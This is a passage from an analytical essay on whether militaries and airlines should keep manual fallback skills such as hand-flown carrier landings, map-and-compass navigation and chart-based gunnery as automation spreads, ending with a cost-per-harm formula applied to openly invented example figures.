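An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the pull of gravity, produces a position error of 45 metres after five minutes and 180 metres after ten. Better sensors stay accurate for longer, but the error keeps growing without another source of position. They work well when a vehicle will soon drive past a jammer, but less well when a GPS outage lasts all week.

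Backup equipment, unlike a skill, doesn't need refresher training, and a headquarters can back up its AI model with one from another supplier. But unaided skill is still useful when a single event disables every aid at once, or when the main aid and its backup disagree and somebody has to decide which is right.

### Landing on a carrier with fewer corrections

A third option is to let a skill go. The US Navy did this with celestial navigation and later reversed the decision. It is now doing something similar with landing jets on carriers by hand, and this time there is much more data.

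A pilot approaching a carrier has to follow a path that slopes down at about three degrees to a moving deck, while holding the jet at the right angle for its tailhook to catch a wire. When flying by hand, the pilot works the stick and throttle together, and correcting one thing usually disturbs another. The pilot can make up to 300 tiny corrections in the final seconds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode*.

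Precision Landing Mode, which the Navy began fitting to its F/A-18s in 2016, simplifies carrier landings. The computer keeps the jet's nose steady and manages the engines. When the pilot moves the stick, the computer adjusts the flaps to bring the jet up or down onto the right path. The pilot still flies the approach, but often with fewer than ten corrections. The F-35C has a similar system.

The article reports that in 598 approaches with the mode on, only one jet missed the wires and had to go round again. The share of approaches that ended in a landing rose from 92% to 98%, so the failure rate fell by three-quarters. Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, who commands the Navy's air forces, tried the mode himself and said "it flew the best pass I've ever seen" (quoted in Laird, 2025, *The Navy Air Boss’s Vision for Developing Tomorrow’s Naval Aviators*).

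### What happens if the mode fails

The 2016 version did not work if the jet had certain faults, so pilots needed manual skill for the hardest landings. An upgrade the Navy began fitting in 2020 works even with one engine out, according to NAVAIR's *Navy’s latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021). The Naval Institute article argues that any electrical damage bad enough to stop the mode would also make a manual landing impossible. If so, manual practice would help with almost no equipment failures, and a pilot whose jet had such damage would have to eject or find a runway.

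But a pilot can end up flying without the mode even when nothing on the jet has failed. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *We Will Pay for Compromising on the T-45 Replacement*, a naval flight officer, who flies in the back seat, describes the first time he and his pilot used the mode at the ship. They switched it on outside its proper conditions and the approach felt wrong, so the pilot turned it off and fell back on his manual habits. A pilot who had only ever landed with the mode would have had no such habits, but would also have known the mode better and might not have made the mistake.

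A more serious case came on 24 January 2022, when an F-35C struck the back edge of the flight deck on the USS *Carl Vinson*. The pilot was trying a faster type of approach for the first time and skipped his landing checklist, according to Defense News' *Pilot error caused F-35 carrier crash and plunge into South China Sea* (2023). He thought the automated mode was on, but he was in manual. *Pilot Error During a Fast Maneuver Blamed for F-35C Crash Aboard Carrier* (Toropin, 2023) reports that he never switched it on in the 27 seconds between lowering the wheels and hitting the deck. He added power only 2.6 seconds before impact. The crash injured six people, including the pilot, and the Navy lost a jet worth more than $115 million.

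The pilot failed at the first step, because he did not notice that he was flying without the landing aid. Lost manual skill seems a poor explanation, since he had been one of the best in his air wing at landing. The sailors on the *McCain* had made a similar mistake when they did not realise which console was steering their ship. The Navy responded by making the landing aid compulsory for F-35 pilots. The investigators also recommended a cockpit indicator to show when the aid is on, which is a much cheaper remedy for this failure than hundreds of practice landings. Making the aid compulsory, however, means that F-35 pilots will get even less practice at landing by hand.

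### Jet students stop going to the carrier

Until recently, every student pilot heading for a Navy fighter had to land a T-45 training jet on a carrier before graduating. The last class under that requirement qualified in March 2025 (TWZ, *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots*). Future fighter pilots now make their first carrier landings later, in the front-line jet they will fly. Foreign students and those bound for the E-2, a radar aircraft that lacks the landing mode, must still qualify in the T-45. Only two of the 26 students who qualified aboard the USS *Dwight D. Eisenhower* in June 2026 were future fighter pilots, and they got places because there was room (Trevithick, 2026, *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training*).

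The Navy's main reasons are speed and money. It is short of pilots, and providing a carrier for qualifications costs more than $1 million a day, according to Lieutenant Commander Trevor Phillips-Levine, a naval aviator quoted in Sandboxx's *The Navy’s plan for its next trainer jet*. The hours saved can go to tactics.

Phillips-Levine also described the best evidence for the change. Between 2022 and 2024 the Navy trained some students without the T-45 carrier landings and compared them with students who had made them. He said the groups differed "in the admin around the boat, not the landing itself", meaning the procedures for operating near the ship. He did not say how many students took part or how large the differences were. The students landed with the mode on, so the trial could not show how either group would do without it.

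Critics had predicted roughly this result. An experienced fighter pilot told TWZ in 2020 that carrier qualification is "more than catching the wire", citing the traffic pattern, the radio calls and the stress. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to about what the students miss, but disagree about whether a briefing and a simulator can provide it.

The flight officer's best argument is that students should make their first mistakes in a smaller, cheaper jet. A T-45 weighs about 13,000 pounds and costs about $4,000 an hour to fly. A Super Hornet, the current model of the F/A-18, lands at 44,000 pounds and costs nearly three times as much per hour. It is better to find out in the T-45 that a student is unsuited to carriers. Sierra Nevada Corporation has also defended live practice, saying that muscle memory saves lives, but it is selling a trainer designed for that practice.

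The available safety data cannot settle the dispute. *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (Everstine, 2025) reported 11 serious flight accidents so far that year. That total covers all kinds of flying, and hardly any pilots trained under the new policy could have reached the fleet by then. A fair test would compare landing accidents between pilots trained under the old and new policies, which may take years because such accidents are rare. Comparing landing grades would give an answer much sooner.

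### Half a million graded landings

The Navy has an unusually good record of how well its pilots landed by hand, because a landing signal officer on the ship or airfield grades every approach. *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings* (Panella, Roberts and Utterberg, 2021) analysed about 571,000 records from 1,713 pilots, nearly all from before the landing mode existed.

F/A-18 pilots' skill faded quickly, with most of the decline in their grades appearing between 10 and 50 days after their last landing practice. Pilots who returned within 20 days were back to their usual standard by the tenth landing. Those who returned later had made up only about two-thirds of the gap by then, though Panella and colleagues suspect that faulty records explain some of the shortfall.

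This is the clearest measurement of a military refresher in this field, and it shows that practice restores performance, at least after short breaks. But the breaks were not randomly assigned, so pilots with long ones may have differed in other ways. Grades are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a safe landing can get a mediocre grade.

Today's pilots still land often, but with the mode on. That may preserve some of their manual skill, or it may teach habits that are wrong without the mode, because the stick does a different job when the mode is on. Panella and colleagues could not predict which effect would be larger because they had no comparison group of pilots who used the mode.

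The Navy could now find out by having a sample of current pilots fly manual approaches to a runway and comparing their grades with the old ones. Few forces have such a large baseline of unaided performance. But Panella and colleagues warned that the Navy no longer supported the database and might lose everything in it.

### Flying by hand on purpose

Unlike the Navy, civil aviation tries to maintain manual skill through ordinary work. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines and charter operators to encourage hand-flying, including occasional whole departures and arrivals. It also suggests practising with different parts of the automation on and off, which is sensible because Casner's pilots missed more speeds on arrival with partial automation than with none.

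The circular is guidance, so airlines can decide how far to follow it. In a safety alert on manual flying, FAA (2022) asked airlines' training managers and check pilots to work it into company policy, lessons and proficiency checks.

The evidence behind the advice is weaker than its wording suggests. A working group that advised the FAA cited Casner's study as showing that mental skills such as navigation "erode quickly if not practiced", although the study could not measure how quickly. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports a survey of 5,650 people who broadly agreed that pilots lose manual skill without regular practice. The survey gathered informed opinion but did not test anyone's flying.

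Ebbatson's finding that pilots with more recent hand-flying controlled their speed more steadily is better evidence that the advice would work, though pilots who choose to hand-fly may be better to begin with. An airline could test this at little cost by asking a randomly chosen half of its pilots to fly two extra arrivals a month by hand, then comparing both halves at their next regular simulator check.

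### Maps, compasses and firing charts

Soldiers on foot usually practise navigation on a land-navigation course. Each soldier gets a map, a compass and the coordinates of several markers hidden in the countryside. The soldier measures the direction to the first marker on the map, converts it to a compass bearing, and walks that bearing while counting paces to estimate the distance. The conversion is necessary because the lines on the map don't point to magnetic north, as the compass does. Where the two differ by 10 degrees, a soldier who forgets to convert will be about 170 metres off course after one kilometre.

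These courses are easy to score, because a soldier either finds the marker or does not. A unit could easily test soldiers before a refresher, just after it and six months later. There is little public evidence that armies do this, or that a refresher on a marked course helps a platoon whose GPS fails at night.

Artillery has a more elaborate fallback. If the computer that works out where to point the gun fails, soldiers plot the gun and the target on a chart and measure the direction and distance between them. They look up the barrel angle for that distance in a table, then correct it for wind, air temperature, the difference in height and the condition of the gun. A second soldier can plot the target separately to catch mistakes.

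A small error in manual gunnery can put a shell on friendly troops. Artillery crews divide a circle into 6,400 mils, and an error of one mil moves the point of impact about one metre sideways for every kilometre of range. A soldier who misreads the direction by 10 mils will therefore miss a target 15 kilometres away by about 150 metres. Crews can practise the calculation indoors without firing, and can check every answer against the computer. This makes manual gunnery one of the cheapest fallback skills to measure, yet published results on how much skill crews lose, or how much a refresher restores, are hard to find.

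### A rule for ranking skills

A commander who cannot keep every skill needs a way to compare a manual carrier landing with an afternoon of map reading. This formula gives the harm that practice prevents for each dollar it costs:

value of practice = (*L* × *H* × *G*) / (*n* × *c*)

*L* is how many times a year the crew will need to do the task while its aid is missing or wrong. *H* is the harm if the crew fails. *G* is the amount by which practice reduces the chance of failure. In the denominator, *n* is the number of practice sessions the skill needs each year, and *c* is the cost of each session.

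Faster decay raises *n*, because a skill that fades in three weeks needs far more sessions than one that lasts all year. A good checklist can reduce *n*. Good backup equipment lowers *L*, which makes practice less valuable. A result above 1 means that the harm prevented is worth more than the practice costs. Commanders who dislike putting a price on harm can use any consistent scale and look only at how the skills rank.

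The table applies the rule to an F/A-18 pilot landing by hand and to a patrol leader navigating by map and compass. Most of the figures are invented.

| | Manual carrier landing | Map and compass |
|---|---|---|
| *L*: losses of the aid a year | 0.01 | 1 |
| *H*: harm per failure | $100 million | $50,000 |
| *G*: fall in chance of failure | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| Harm prevented a year | $18,000 | $12,500 |
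| *n*: sessions a year | 18 | 4 |
| *c*: cost per session | $11,500 | $500 |
| Cost a year | $207,000 | $2,000 |
| Value of practice | 0.09 | 6 |

The pilot makes 100 carrier landings a year and has to land without the landing mode on one in 10,000 of them. On those landings, an unpractised pilot crashes one time in 50 and a practised pilot one time in 500. A crash costs $100 million, including the value placed on the crew's lives. The number of sessions is based on Panella's finding that ten landings restored pilots' skill after breaks of up to 20 days. Each session takes an hour of flying, and its cost is based on the flight officer's comparison with the T-45.

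The patrol leader has a one-in-ten chance each year of fighting an enemy that jams GPS, and would lose GPS ten times in such a year. Practice cuts the chance of getting lost each time from 40% to 15%. One in 200 lost patrols leads to a death, and a life is valued at $10 million.

On these assumptions, manual landings and map reading prevent similar amounts of harm, but map reading costs about a hundredth as much. Any one figure in the table could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing which skill ranks higher. The result supports the Navy's decision not to spend flying hours on manual landings and the Army's decision to go back to maps.

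If pilots can practise in a simulator at $1,000 a session, the cost falls to $18,000 a year and the value rises to 1, so practice just about pays for itself. This assumes that simulator landings restore skill as well as real ones do. The Navy should check that assumption before relying on it.

*L* is the figure most worth measuring. Flying practice would break even if each pilot had to land without the mode about once in nine years, or once in 870 landings. Equipment failures may well be rarer than that, but *L* should also include the times a pilot forgets to switch the mode on or switches it off in confusion, which the Navy could count from flight recorders.

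### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The formula treats each loss as a separate event. If a whole army loses GPS on the same night, lost patrols cannot call on their neighbours for help, so each failure does more harm. A commander should raise *H* for any aid that every unit could lose at once, including an AI model that a supplier can withdraw.

The rule also undervalues skills that crews use to check their aids, as Reid argued. A gunner who can estimate a barrel angle by hand may catch a bad coordinate in a computer that seems to be working. Those cases belong in *L*, but they are easy to leave out because nobody records an error that a gunner quietly corrected.

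A squadron can keep just one crew proficient in a skill, provided that crew can teach the others, and expand the training when a war looks likely. This works for map reading, which soldiers can relearn in the weeks before they deploy, but not for a failure that arrives without warning, when each crew has to rely on the skill it already has.

Finally, the formula ignores how hard a decision is to reverse. The Navy expects to fly the T-45 until 2040, so for now it could send its fighter students back to the carrier within months. According to TWZ's *Navy's T-45 Replacement*, the next trainer will not be able to land on a carrier, and students will break off their practice approaches before touching down. Once the last T-45 retires, pilots will be able to practise real carrier landings only in front-line aircraft.
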